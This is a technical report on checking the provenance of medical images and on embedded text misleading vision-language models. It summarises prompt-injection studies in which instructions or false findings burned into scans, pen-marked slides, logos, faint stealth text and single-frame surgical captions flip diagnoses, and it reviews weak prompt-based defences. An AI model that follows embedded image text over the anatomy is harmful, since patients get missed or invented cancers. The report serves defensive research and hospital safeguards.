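# Checking the source of medical images and removing embedded text before multimodal AI models read them

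## How a medical image reaches a multimodal model, and where text enters it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text. Its proposed medical uses include interpreting scans, writing notes and supporting decisions. A VLM can also read text within an image, so a word typed onto an ultrasound frame, a number inked on a glass slide or a logo in the corner of a photograph can affect its answer, as the anatomy does. This text is often useful, since much of it records things like which side of the body is in view, but sometimes it changes the diagnosis.

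Before the model receives an image, one type of control checks where the image came from and whether anyone has altered it since. A second type finds text in the image and flags or removes it. Both depend on how hospitals store images and how models take them as input.

### What the model does with an image

Companies rarely publish the internals of their largest models, but *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an openly available family of models whose design is fairly typical. Software first scales the picture to a size the model accepts and divides it into small squares called patches. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns the patches into lists of numbers. A much smaller network then merges the lists from each two-by-two block of patches into one "visual token", which has the same format as the tokens that stand for pieces of words. The language model receives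 visual tokens and word tokens in one sequence and generates its answer from both.

Patch size and scaling differ between providers. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide to its Claude models, Claude works on patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image uses ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ visual tokens. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. An ultrasound frame of 1,024 by 768 pixels therefore becomes 37 × 28 = 1,036 tokens for Claude and 32 × 24 = 768 patches for OpenAI's models.

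Qwen3-VL processes text in an image with the same encoder it uses for anatomy, without a separate optical character recognition (OCR) program to locate and transcribe the text. *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification* (2026) therefore lists it as "OCR-free". To train the model to read, the Qwen team collected 30 million images with transcriptions, synthesised roughly 30 million more to cover 29 further languages, and added millions of PDF documents.

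Researchers have begun to trace what happens next by studying attention heads, small components of the language model that weight earlier parts of the input as the model produces each new token. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) proposed that some heads specialise in picking out image patches that contain characters, and that these work independently of the heads that copy words from the typed prompt. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, found considerable overlap. They ranked heads separately for transcribing images and for retrieving typed text. In the small model Qwen2-VL-2B, the two top-20 lists shared 13 heads for running text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. Disabling the 20 leading retrieval heads raised the error in transcribing images (normalised edit distance, where 0 is perfect) from 0.11 to 0.62. The effect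 was weaker in a newer model of the same size, where disabling 27 heads raised the error from 0.012 to 0.166. If larger models work similarly, some of the same heads process text in a picture and text in the prompt, which would help explain why a model can treat the one like the other.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, tried to suppress text reading by altering the internal activity of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each model's activity on photographs with its activity on copies with the text painted out, isolated the directions in which the two differed, and removed them while the model ran. Reading accuracy in Qwen3-VL-4B fell by as much as 69.6 percentage points, and with the best choice of layers, performance on other tasks fell only slightly. In InternVL3.5-4B, however, the intervention also lowered a spatial-reasoning score from 69%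 to 25%. A hospital that rents a closed model cannot access its internals, so it has to intervene on the image itself.

### The DICOM file

Hospitals keep scans in DICOM, the standard file format and network protocol of medical imaging. A DICOM file has a header and pixel data, which are the grey or colour values of the image. The header lists attributes such as the patient's name, the machine's settings and the image's dimensions, each with a numbered tag. *Automatic classification of medical image modality and anatomical location* explains that the format holds the header and pixel data in one file so that nobody separates them by accident.

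Some attributes accept free text, such as Image Comments, where a user can enter any remark. Another attribute, Burned In Annotation, has the value YES or NO depending on whether the pixels contain enough annotation to identify the patient and the date of the image (DICOM, 2026). A frame covered in measurements and remarks, but without a name, can therefore correctly have the value NO. The attribute is also optional, and people fill it in badly. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* reports that it was "routinely inaccurate" in files from the researchers' own hospital.

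### One ultrasound frame, from the scanner to the model

If the frame of 1,024 by 768 pixels comes from a breast ultrasound examination, the first text enters at the scanner. *BUSClean*, a paper on software for cleaning breast ultrasound images, lists what the American College of Radiology wants on every such examination. Names, dates and identification numbers typically go into the header, while the side, the position on the breast, the orientation of the transducer and the distance from the nipple usually go into the pixels. The sonographer may also add a note about a painful area or a scar. The scanner adds its own marks, and the fetal scans in *Using deep-learning in fetal ultrasound analysis for diagnosis of cystic hygroma* had calipers, icons and traces on them, as well as patient details along the borders. Anyone at the console can therefore write on the frame, as can the scanner's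 software. The text replaces whatever part of the image lay under it. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* notes the same of X-rays. The machine applies the annotation before it sends the file on, so nobody downstream can recover the unannotated image.

The scanner sends the file to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores and distributes the hospital's images. The header and pixels normally arrive together and intact, although a system may apply lossy compression to the pixels, which a DICOM attribute can record. The weak point at this stage is that the PACS also holds many images that came from elsewhere. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) maps these routes and points to outside radiologists, whose images reach the hospital through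 servers with varying protection or on unprotected CDs or DVDs, which anyone who handled them could have altered.

Most of the record is lost at export. Anthropic and OpenAI accept only PNG, JPEG, WebP and GIF files, so a person or a script has to convert the frame, in this example to a PNG. A plain conversion drops the header and may also drop grey levels. A CT scanner measures far more levels than the 256 of an ordinary PNG, so software picks a range, called the window, and maps it onto 0 to 255. With the lung setting in *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* (centre −500, width 1,400, in the units of CT density), everything below −1,200 turns black and everything above 200 turns white. Text in grey levels outside the window would disappear too, though another window might show it. The loss can matter for diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline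 for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection* reports a measurable drop in performance after export to 8-bit PNGs, which 16-bit PNGs reversed. An ultrasound frame usually loses less, since scanners commonly store it at 8 bits per channel.

Resolution can be lost in the same step. *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* describes radiographs that were all exported at a width of 1,024 pixels. Anyone with an image editor can add text at this stage, and software may stamp an institution's logo in a corner for legitimate reasons. An ordinary PNG contains no record of such changes that a recipient could check.

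The image may shrink again at the last step, the provider's interface. By default, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would receive the frame at full size, but the "low" detail setting reduces it to 512 by 384 pixels, which shrinks 20-pixel-tall letters to 10 pixels. Combining images in one file can shrink text even more. *Adaptive RAG-Assisted MRI Platform (ARAMP) for Brain Metastasis Detection and Reporting* arranged up to ten MRI slices in one PNG, in two rows of five, for GPT-4o. Ten ultrasound frames in that layout would be 5,120 pixels wide. Claude models on Anthropic's standard resolution tier scale an image down to at most 1,568 pixels on its long edge, which would leave each frame about 313 pixels wide and each letter about 6 pixels tall. Any text on one frame would also be in the same image as the other nine frames.

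If the hospital copied the header into the PNG's own metadata, the model still could not use it. Anthropic states that Claude does not receive metadata from images, and OpenAI states that its models process neither metadata nor original file names. Other software therefore has to check an image's origin before the model receives it. Clusmann and colleagues also warn that a malicious browser extension alone could alter what a clinician submits to the provider through a web page. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise against relying on their models for specialised scans such as CT.

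### Where the text sits

Text can accompany a medical image in several places, and the conversion to PNG treats them differently.

| Kind of text | Where it sits | Example | After a plain conversion to PNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned-in text | In the pixel values | Side of the body on an ultrasound frame | Stays |
| Overlay text | Apart from the pixel data; a viewer draws it at display | A reader's annotation on a CT slice | Drops out, unless the software draws it into the picture |
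| Text on the photographed object | In the scene, and so in the pixel values | Slide label, pen mark, marking on skin | Stays |
| Header text | In the attributes | Image Comments | Drops out, unless the software copies it into the prompt |

Overlay text is the least predictable of these. In DICOM (2024), an overlay plane is a grid of single bits that can form words, and an image can have up to sixteen planes. A separate object, the presentation state, can control a plane's colour or brightness, hide the plane, or add text for the viewer to draw. Without a presentation state, the standard doesn't specify the colour or brightness. Two programs can therefore convert the same file into different PNGs, one with the words and one without. A screenshot turns any overlay text on the screen into burned-in text.

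Text on the object differs from the rest because no clean digital version of the image ever existed. Pathologists write on glass slides to record lymph node counts, tumour stage or requests for further tests. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues examined 3,795 slides in a large public cancer archive and found pen marks on 11.6% on average, ranging from 0.9% in the ovarian cancer collection to 32.8% in the prostate one. Curators may have cleaned some of those slides before upload. In five German pathology institutes, which each screened at least 100 random cases, 18.1% of slides had marks, and two thirds of the marked slides had readable text. The German figure is probably the better guide for a hospital, though the sample is small.

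### Prompt injection, deliberate and incidental

Prompt injection is content in a model's input data that acts as an instruction or as false evidence and changes the model's output against the user's intent. Clusmann and colleagues, in their oncology study, define it more narrowly, as an additional hidden instruction. The wider definition is more useful for medical images because a false statement, such as "No tumour seen" burned into a CT slice with a tumour in it, can do the same damage as a command.

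Instructions addressed to an AI model are easier for a defender to detect than false statements, because they don't belong on a scan and software can flag them without any medical knowledge. A false statement may have exactly the same wording as a true one. Telling them apart requires examining the tissue in the image, which is the task the hospital gave the model.

An injection is deliberate when somebody places the text to change the answer. It is incidental when the text changes the answer without anyone intending it, as with a label from the wrong case or the logo of a prostate cancer centre on a slide of ovarian tissue. Even an instruction can be incidental, such as a note on a slide asking a colleague for molecular tests. *A pen mark is all you need* argues that incidental injection is the more realistic threat because it needs no attacker, only a clinician with a pen. *Coupled or Independent?*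 (2026), a paper on medical AI agents, also distinguishes the two in its review of earlier attacks. Tests have shown that both deliberate and incidental text can change diagnoses.

The controls try to determine where an image came from and what text it contains, because software cannot identify intent from the pixels.

Checking an image's source and checking it for text are separate tasks, and passing one check does not settle the other. Suppose a hospital's own scanner digitises a glass slide and sends the file straight to the archive, where nobody alters it. The file's origin is beyond doubt, but if the pathologist wrote another patient's lymph node count on the glass, the image contains that wrong count. Proof that the file is unaltered shows only that the count was there from the start. Or suppose a chest radiograph arrives by email as a PNG with no text on it. It passes the text check,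 but it may belong to a different patient, or somebody may have edited a nodule out of the lung.

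## What embedded text does to medical answers

Researchers measure the effect of embedded text by showing a model the same medical image with and without the text and comparing the answers. False text has usually greatly reduced the models' accuracy, in some tests to zero.

### Findings written on a scan

Clusmann and colleagues ran the first such test in medicine, an oncology study, between June and September 2024. They took one image from each of 18 patients with a clearly visible, laboratory-confirmed cancer. The set contained three each of liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, melanoma photographs, endoscopy images and stained tissue images. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template, then repeated the request with an added instruction to report the organ as healthy. They placed this instruction in the typed prompt, in the image, or in another image sent just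 before it. A physician judged whether each answer missed the lesion. The study counted an answer as harmless if the model refused or reported that it had ignored the lesion as instructed.

Four models recognised the organs often enough to take part, and the injections raised the miss rate of each one.

| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
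| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

In this study, the attack success rate (ASR) is the difference between the two miss rates, so it does not count lesions that a model would have missed anyway. GPT-4o's ASR was 67 percentage points. The average ASR by image type ranged from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for stained tissue, but three patients per type are too few to rank the types. The study covered 594 attacks. All four models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists in medicine than of how severely it affects current models.

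*OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, with ten VLMs, 600 brain MRI studies and 27,000 model calls. The models only had to say whether a tumour was present. Without added text, their median accuracy was 0.69, their median sensitivity (the share of tumours they found) was 0.79, and their median specificity (the share of tumour-free scans they recognised as such) was 0.59. When the researchers put visible radiology report text on the images, specificity fell to 0.00 in all ten models, meaning that every model reported a tumour on every tumour-free scan. The median ASR was 0.97.

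The text in the oncology study made models miss cancers, whereas here it made them report cancers that weren't there. A missed cancer delays treatment, and a false report of one can lead to more scans or a biopsy. An attacker could cause either error without knowing any patient's diagnosis by putting the same sentence on every image, since it will be false for many of the patients.

### Labels, logos and single words

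Incidental text can do the same damage. In the pathology study that counted pen marks on slides, Clusmann and colleagues also tested how such marks affect Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They used tissue from 72 patients and made three versions of each image: one with no label, one with a correct label and one with a wrong label. With three repeats and two prompts, they collected 3,888 observations across the three models.

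For 42 of the patients, the label was a short note in a handwriting style, placed on the emptiest part of the image. It gave the stage of a colorectal tumour, the number of lymph nodes containing breast cancer, or the mutation in a thyroid cancer. Without labels, the three models averaged 52% accuracy on tumour stage, 31% on lymph nodes and 64% on mutations. With wrong labels, every model scored 0% across the three tasks, although the wrong stages and lymph node counts were at least two steps from the correct ones. With correct labels, both Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%.

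The other 30 patients had ovarian or prostate cancer, and the models had to choose the organ from five options. The researchers put the logo of an invented cancer centre in the corner of the images. A logo for the wrong organ reduced accuracy from 30% to 9% for Claude 3 Opus, from 43% to 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 18% to 0% for GPT-4o. A logo for the right organ raised accuracy to at least 90% for all three models.

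With the embedded text present, the tissue hardly affected the answer. The text is still useful evidence, since most pathologists' labels are probably correct, and even the logo is some evidence because a prostate cancer centre mostly handles prostate tissue. But a model that only copies labels is exactly as accurate as the labels. If 95 of 100 labels are right, it scores 95%, far above what these models achieved from tissue alone. A hospital that tested it on labelled slides would conclude that it was excellent at reading tissue, and would discover the mistake only on slides where the label was wrong or missing.

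Newer models copy text in the same way. In an April 2026 study in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues gave 52 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions) to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Half showed benign moles and half showed invasive melanomas, and each model classified each image three times per condition. Accuracy on the unaltered images was between 58.3% and 62.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then added one small word naming the wrong diagnosis to a corner of each image. Accuracy fell to 0% for Claude and Gemini and to 1.9% (3 of 156 answers) for GPT-5.4.

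The word was always wrong, so an accuracy of 0% means the model agreed with it every time. Güler and colleagues call this a worst case, since whoever places the word has to know the true diagnosis. They also say similar text could appear by accident, for example as a diagnosis left on a screenshot from a teaching file or a label that software adds during export.

The researchers also put the same word in the file's metadata, with nothing written on the picture, and accuracy again fell to 0% for Gemini and GPT-5.4 and to 0.6% for Claude. This result is harder to explain, because Anthropic and OpenAI both state in their documentation that their models do not receive image metadata. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers used the companies' consumer websites, where other software could extract the word and pass it on before the model answers. They did not establish which metadata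 field or which component was responsible. Until this is known, a hospital has reason to treat metadata as a second route for text, despite the companies' documentation.

### Text that people may overlook

A clinician who looks at an image before submitting it could catch a false sentence in large white letters. Stealth text, which is too faint or small for a person to notice, is meant to get past that check.

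In the oncology study, Clusmann and colleagues repeated their attacks with tiny text and with text in almost the same shade as the background. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, both were about as harmful as large, clear text. For the Claude models, low contrast weakened the attack. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of lesions with high-contrast text and 14% with low-contrast text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% and 33%. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% of lesions on clean images, more than it did with low-contrast text, which suggests that it did not pick up the faint words.

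Akbasli and colleagues found that their stealth text lowered median accuracy from 0.69 to 0.43, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.57. The median false-positive rate, the share of tumour-free scans on which a model reported a tumour, roughly doubled from 0.41 on clean images (one minus the specificity) to 0.84. Visible text raised it to 1.00, so hiding the text weakened the attack on this measure too.

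Whether people can see the embedded text is less certain than its effect on the models. Clusmann and colleagues call theirs non-obvious to observers, but their methods section describes no experiment in which people looked for it. Akbasli and colleagues describe theirs as imperceptible to human reviewers, but their abstract omits the letter size, the contrast, the number of reviewers, and whether reviewers could zoom in and adjust the brightness, as radiologists routinely do. Whether a reader notices the text may also depend on the quality of the screen and how much time the reader has.

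The results show that models differ in how well they read hidden text, so text that one model ignores may mislead another. A text detector tuned on one model could therefore miss text that misleads another.

### Text in surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) examined how long embedded text has to stay on screen in a video to affect a model's answers. The study used 100 short clips of keyhole surgery and colonoscopy, most of them 30 seconds long. The tasks included spotting bleeding, polyps or a sponge left in the abdomen, and rating the surgeon's skill. The researchers added a caption in the top right corner that resembled the status line of an automatic detector and gave a false result. It appeared in the first frame only, the last frame only, the first half of the clip, or throughout. They ran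 the tests in February 2026 on models released in 2024 and 2025.

| Model | No caption | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The figures are mean accuracies over all tasks. Accuracy fell further in every model when the text was shown for longer, but even one frame of text out of roughly 750 lowered it. For GPT-o4-mini-high, a caption in only the last frame lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points. A safeguard that checks only a few sampled frames from each clip for text could easily miss a caption that brief.

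Zhang and colleagues also typed a false statement into the prompt itself, where one would expect a model to give it the most weight. Accuracy fell to 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.21 for the other two models. These values are close to those for a caption shown throughout the clip, so text in the pixels influenced the models about as much as text in the prompt.

In a smaller experiment with ten clips that showed bleeding and ten that did not, false captions lowered accuracy on both sets. On the clips without bleeding, a caption describing bleeding lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.03. On the clips with bleeding, a caption stating that there was none lowered Qwen's accuracy to 0.42 and lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust of the four models, from 1.00 to 0.77.

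The researchers then disguised the denial as a line of equipment information, like the gas flow readings on surgical displays. GPT-o4-mini-high scored 0.50, the same as with the open caption and down from 0.80 without text, and Qwen 2.5-VL fell to 0.58. The Gemini models were largely unaffected, scoring 0.90 and 0.93. With ten clips and three repeats, 0.93 means only two wrong answers out of thirty, so the Gemini results show little effect either way. The other two models' results show that text can still do harm when it looks like part of the display. Because the surgical team would have little reason to question such text, Zhang and colleagues conclude that people watching the screen are not a sufficient safeguard.

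### Whether the answer gives a warning

Software could detect a misled model if its answers became hesitant or inconsistent, but the models Güler and colleagues tested did not become less confident on average. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Averaged over the three kinds of injection, confidence was slightly higher than on clean images for Claude and Gemini and 6.3 points higher for GPT-5.4, even though almost every answer was wrong.

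Asking the same question several times didn't help either. Over three rounds, the models contradicted themselves in 15.4% to 25.0% of cases on clean images, but in only 0% to 1.9% with injected text. Consistency is a common test of whether a language model's answer is reliable, and here it would have made the wrong answers caused by injected text look more reliable than the answers on clean images. This is probably because a hard skin lesion leaves a model uncertain, whereas a printed word is easy to read the same way three times.

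The rest of the answer stayed plausible as well, so a clinician would see an ordinary description with the opposite diagnosis. The prompt also asked for details such as the lesion's size, its place on the body and the patient's age. Average accuracy on these details fell slightly, from 45.9% to 44.3%, and only the small drop for lesion size was statistically significant.

In the pathology study, Clusmann and colleagues told the models to flag anything suspicious or contradictory. The models raised flags significantly more often when labels were wrong in the mutation task, but there was no clear pattern for tumour stage or lymph nodes. In the surgical tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes warned that the caption did not match the video. Such warnings are useful, but the lack of one does not show that the embedded text is correct.

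Another idea is to have the model write out its reasoning and to look for contradictions. Zhang and colleagues had their models assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict. A false caption on screen led to errors in these assessments as well as in the verdict. GPT-o4-mini-high judged flow correctly in 37% of cases and quantity in 33%, down from 73% for each, and its final verdict was right in 37%. Across the models, colour assessments were less affected.

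The researchers interpret this as damage to perception at an early stage. However, the written steps are also part of the model's output, and if the caption had already determined the verdict, the model could have produced steps to match. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Zhang and colleagues propose software that raises an alarm when the steps conflict with the verdict. Under either explanation, this safeguard would catch an output that describes flowing red blood but concludes there is no bleeding, but it would miss one that describes the scene wrongly from the start.

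### Defensive instructions and supervising models

The cheapest defence is to warn the model in the prompt. Three of the studies tried this, with modest results.

In the oncology study, Clusmann and colleagues reminded the models to follow the highest ethical standards. They also tried using a second instance of the same model as a supervisor, which received the first answer, searched the image for malicious content, and either repeated the answer or wrote its own. Neither method worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, even when the two were combined. Such a supervisor reads the same image, including the embedded text, so whatever misled the first instance can mislead the second.

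Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. With the ethical reminder, it reported no lesion in 27.8% of 54 scenarios, down from 64.8% without it. Some of the remaining failures may be ordinary mistakes, since the model missed 17% of lesions even without any injection. The reminder may therefore have removed a large part of the attack's effect.

The same model gained little in the pathology study, where Clusmann and colleagues told it to look only at the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks. Its accuracy with misleading text rose from 2.8% to 6.5%, which could be chance. Claude 3 Opus went from 4.2% to 4.7%, and GPT-4o stayed at 0%. With correct labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 91% to 100% under the new prompt, which suggests that it followed the labels more closely after the researchers told it to ignore them.

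The researchers suggest that their two studies differed because of the kind of text embedded in the images. An instruction to call a cancer healthy is plainly improper, so an appeal to ethics gives the model grounds to refuse it. A stage written on a slide is normal, and every stage on the list is a possible answer, so the model has nothing unethical to refuse. If they are right, defensive prompts will help more against commands than against false statements, and accidental text in hospitals is mostly statements.

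Akbasli and colleagues tested a multi-stage defence they call immune prompting, which also helped only in part. Against stealth text, it reduced the median ASR from 0.57 to 0.44 and raised median accuracy from 0.43 to 0.56, restoring about half of the accuracy that the text had removed. The median false-positive rate was still 0.67, and three of the ten models continued to report a tumour on every tumour-free scan. A hospital could include such a prompt, since it takes little effort to add, but would need to know which kind of model it was using to judge whether the prompt would help.

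Step-by-step reasoning was an equally unpredictable defence. In the bleeding clips with a false caption, it raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

### From experiments to patients

In all these experiments, the researchers added the text themselves, and little is known about how often such text misleads models in real hospitals. Zhang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that little evidence exists on how common these attacks are or what effect they have had. In December 2024, Clusmann and colleagues called deliberate attacks hypothetical so far because no VLM was licensed as a medical device.

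The choice of models is one reason for caution. The studies used general-purpose models that nobody had validated for diagnosis, and several performed poorly even on images without embedded text. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas on clean images. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* compared seven general and biomedical models without any attack and also found limited accuracy. Those models often changed their answers when they received clinical information, sometimes from right to wrong. A model that interprets an image poorly may rely on text instead, and a stronger one might resist it. The surgical results loosely fit this explanation, since the most accurate model was also the most robust.

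Medical training might help for the same reason. EKFZ for Digital Health, which co-led the pathology study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, presumes in *Potential weakness of popular AI models* that models specially trained on tissue images would make fewer such errors, but the study did not test any.

*On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models, two of them medically trained, with text beside the image rather than inside it. The study used 10,000 chest radiographs and 2,000 eye scans, each with its clinical text, and replaced either the text or the image with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Replacing the image changed little, but replacing the text turned so many correct answers into wrong ones that models did far worse than chance. The medically trained LLaVA-Med was less affected than the general models, but it was still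 susceptible and was often confident when wrong. Medical training seems to reduce the problem without removing it, though this evidence comes only from text supplied separately from the image.

The tests are also simpler than clinical work, since most used a single image and a forced choice. In a hospital, a model might receive a hundred slices, earlier scans and a medical history, which could dilute the effect of one false label. The surgical clips give some support for this, because text in one frame did less harm than text in every frame. The samples were also small, with 18 patients, 52 skin lesions and ten clips per task. Repeating each question three times makes the answers more reliable but adds no patients. A fall from 60% to 0% is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the exact rates would probably change with other images.

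A deliberate attacker needs access to the image, either by one of the routes described in the oncology study or, in surgery, through a compromised link between the camera system and the model. An attacker with full control of that link could also swap the image or alter the answer on its way back. Embedded text matters more for people with less access. An outside clinic that supplies images on a disc, or a patient who uploads a photograph, can add text to an image without access to the hospital's systems.

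Accidental text can mislead a model without an attacker having access to the images, and its frequency has been partly measured. In the five German pathology institutes, 30.1% of cases included at least one marked slide, and the survey's figures imply that roughly 12% of all slides carried words or numbers that a model could copy. The harm depends on how many of those notes are wrong for the question asked and how often clinicians would notice the wrong answer, neither of which is known. If one readable note in a hundred were wrong, a laboratory that passed 100,000 slides a year to a model that copies labels would get about 120 wrong answers a year from this cause alone.

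## Provenance records and digital signatures in DICOM

A plain conversion to PNG discards the DICOM header, so a hospital has to check an image's origin before converting it. Header attributes can record which equipment made the image and what later software did to it. A digital signature, a short block of data that software calculates from the file with a secret key, lets a recipient detect later changes.

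### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Provenance is the record of where an image came from and what people and software have done to it since. Integrity means the data has not changed since a given moment, such as signing. Authenticity of the source means the device or person named as the source produced or approved the file. Truth of the content means the picture and any text on it describe the patient correctly. A file can have some of these without the others.

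| Case | Provenance record | Integrity since signing | Authentic source | True content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sonographer types the wrong side on a frame, and the scanner signs the file | Complete | Yes | Yes | No |
| A correct scan has no signature | Possibly complete, but unprotected | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Someone alters a scan on its way to the archive, and the archive signs it | Lacks the alteration | Yes | Shown for the archive, not the scanner | No |
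| An archive recompresses a correct, signed scan | May mention the compression | The check fails | No longer provable from this signature | Yes |

A frame that the sonographer mislabelled still passes every technical check, because the scanner signed the label as typed. An unsigned scan may be perfectly good, but the recipient has to trust the sender.

A scan that someone altered before signing is the most deceptive of these cases. Its valid signature shows that nothing has changed since the archive signed it, but a hurried reader could think nothing has changed since the scanner made the image. A signature's value therefore depends on how soon after acquisition someone applies it.

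### What the header records

A CT slice that comes straight from the scanner would normally have the values ORIGINAL and PRIMARY in its Image Type attribute. According to the copy of the standard on Innolitics's website, ORIGINAL means that the pixel values are based on original or source data, and DERIVED means that software calculated them from the pixels of other images. PRIMARY means that the image is a direct result of examining the patient, and SECONDARY means that it comes from a later step.

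If a workstation sharpens a slice and saves the result as a new image, the new file should be marked DERIVED. The workstation enters itself as the equipment that made the file and lists the scanner in the Contributing Equipment Sequence, with a code for "Acquisition Equipment" (DICOM, 2022). Other attributes, in the General Reference Module, identify the source image and describe the derivation, so a reader can trace the sharpened slice back to the scanner's original.

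A gateway (a program that passes files between systems) does not create a new image if it only corrects the patient's number. The scanner remains the equipment that made the file, and the gateway adds itself as "Modifying Equipment". It may also add an entry to the Original Attributes Sequence with the old number, the date, the name of the system and a reason. The permitted reasons are COERCE, for example when a hospital replaces another hospital's patient numbers with its own; CORRECT, for mistakes such as an operator choosing the wrong patient from the worklist; and CONVERT, for changes of format.

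The Contributing Equipment Sequence is optional in DICOM. If software includes an entry, it has to give only the purpose and the manufacturer, so the serial number, software version, operator and date can all be missing. An image may therefore have been handled or changed in ways the record doesn't show.

A header entry also does not prove that the event it records happened. DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) introduced an attribute that is set to YES when a file's content is wholly or partly artificial, for instance when it was made with generative AI. Without the flag, such files can look exactly like real ones, because they may be used as training or test data. The notes allow a synthetic file to include a real scanner's model name and an X-ray voltage, even though no such scanner or X-rays produced the image. A header without the flag may therefore describe an examination that never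 took place. According to the proposal, the flag is not meant to stop people who insert fake images into medical records, since they would ignore it.

The other attributes have the same weakness. Anyone who can write to an unsigned file can change DERIVED to ORIGINAL or delete an entry from its history, so unsigned header values are only claims by whoever last wrote the file. They're still useful for catching accidental mistakes, since nobody is trying to hide those. For example, a converter that finds the value SECONDARY can hold the image for review, because it may be a screenshot with a reader's annotations burned into it.

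### How a DICOM signature works

A digital signature lets a recipient check some of these claims. The DICOM standard has included the procedure for many years, and *Update digital signatures and hash algorithms* (2025), a proposed revision from DICOM, describes it in current terms.

1. The signing software chooses which attributes to protect and writes their tags into a list called Data Elements Signed. The pixel data counts as one of these attributes.
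2. It puts the listed attributes into a fixed encoding, usually with the tag, data type, length and value of each, and appends details of the signature itself, such as its date.
3. It runs the resulting bytes through a hash function, which reduces them to a short code called a digest. Any change to the bytes, even to one pixel, produces a different digest.
4. It signs the digest with a private key that only the signer should have.
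5. It stores the signature in the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer and contains or points to the matching public key.

An uncompressed colour ultrasound frame of 1,024 by 768 pixels contains about 2.4 million bytes of pixel data. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte digest for an image of any size.

To verify the signature, the recipient's software reads the list of protected attributes, recalculates the digest from the received file, and uses the public key to check the signature against that digest. It also has to check that the certificate comes from an issuer the recipient trusts, because anyone can create a key and a certificate with a hospital's name on it. If both checks succeed, the listed attributes still have the values they had when the holder of the private key signed them.

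The signature's date is weaker evidence because the signing software enters it, and DICOM warns that it is "not completely verifiable". A signer who needs stronger evidence can send the signature to an outside service, which returns a certified timestamp. The timestamp shows that the signature existed by that time, though the image could be much older.

### Who signs, and what the signature covers

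DICOM defines separate signatures for machines and people. The equipment or software that creates a file adds a Creator signature, which is meant to show that the pixels have not changed since then. Service or installation engineers typically set up the key for this signature. A technician or physician who approves the image adds an Authorization signature after identifying themselves with a login or smart card. According to DICOM (2026), this signature is meant to show that the pixels are the same ones that person saw.

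One file can contain both Creator and Authorization signatures. If the sonographer's note on the frame is wrong, the Creator signature will protect the wrong note too. The Authorization signature gives someone another chance to notice the mistake, and it identifies who approved the image, so the hospital knows whom to ask.

DICOM (2024) requires a Creator signature to cover attributes including the file, study and series identifiers, the equipment attributes, any overlays, and the image attributes with the pixels. It does not require the signature to cover the patient's name and number or the Synthetic Data flag. Someone could therefore put another patient's name on a genuine scan without invalidating a signature that covers only the required attributes. An Authorization signature must also cover every value that the technician or physician could check, such as those shown on the screen,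 which would normally include the name.

Software that reports only "signature valid" doesn't show which attributes were signed. Before an image goes to a model, the hospital's software should read the list of signed attributes and confirm that it includes the pixels, the patient's identity and anything else later steps need. Signers may protect more than the minimum, so a hospital buying a scanner could ask for its signatures to cover the patient's attributes.

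DICOM (2026) also still permits the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 for new signatures, and every verifier must be able to check signatures that use them. Researchers have shown for both functions that an attacker can construct two different files with the same digest, so a signature on one would also be valid for the other. The attacker would have to prepare both files before the signing, which is harder than editing a scan afterwards, but a hospital has no good reason to accept the risk with new equipment because the standard also permits SHA-256.

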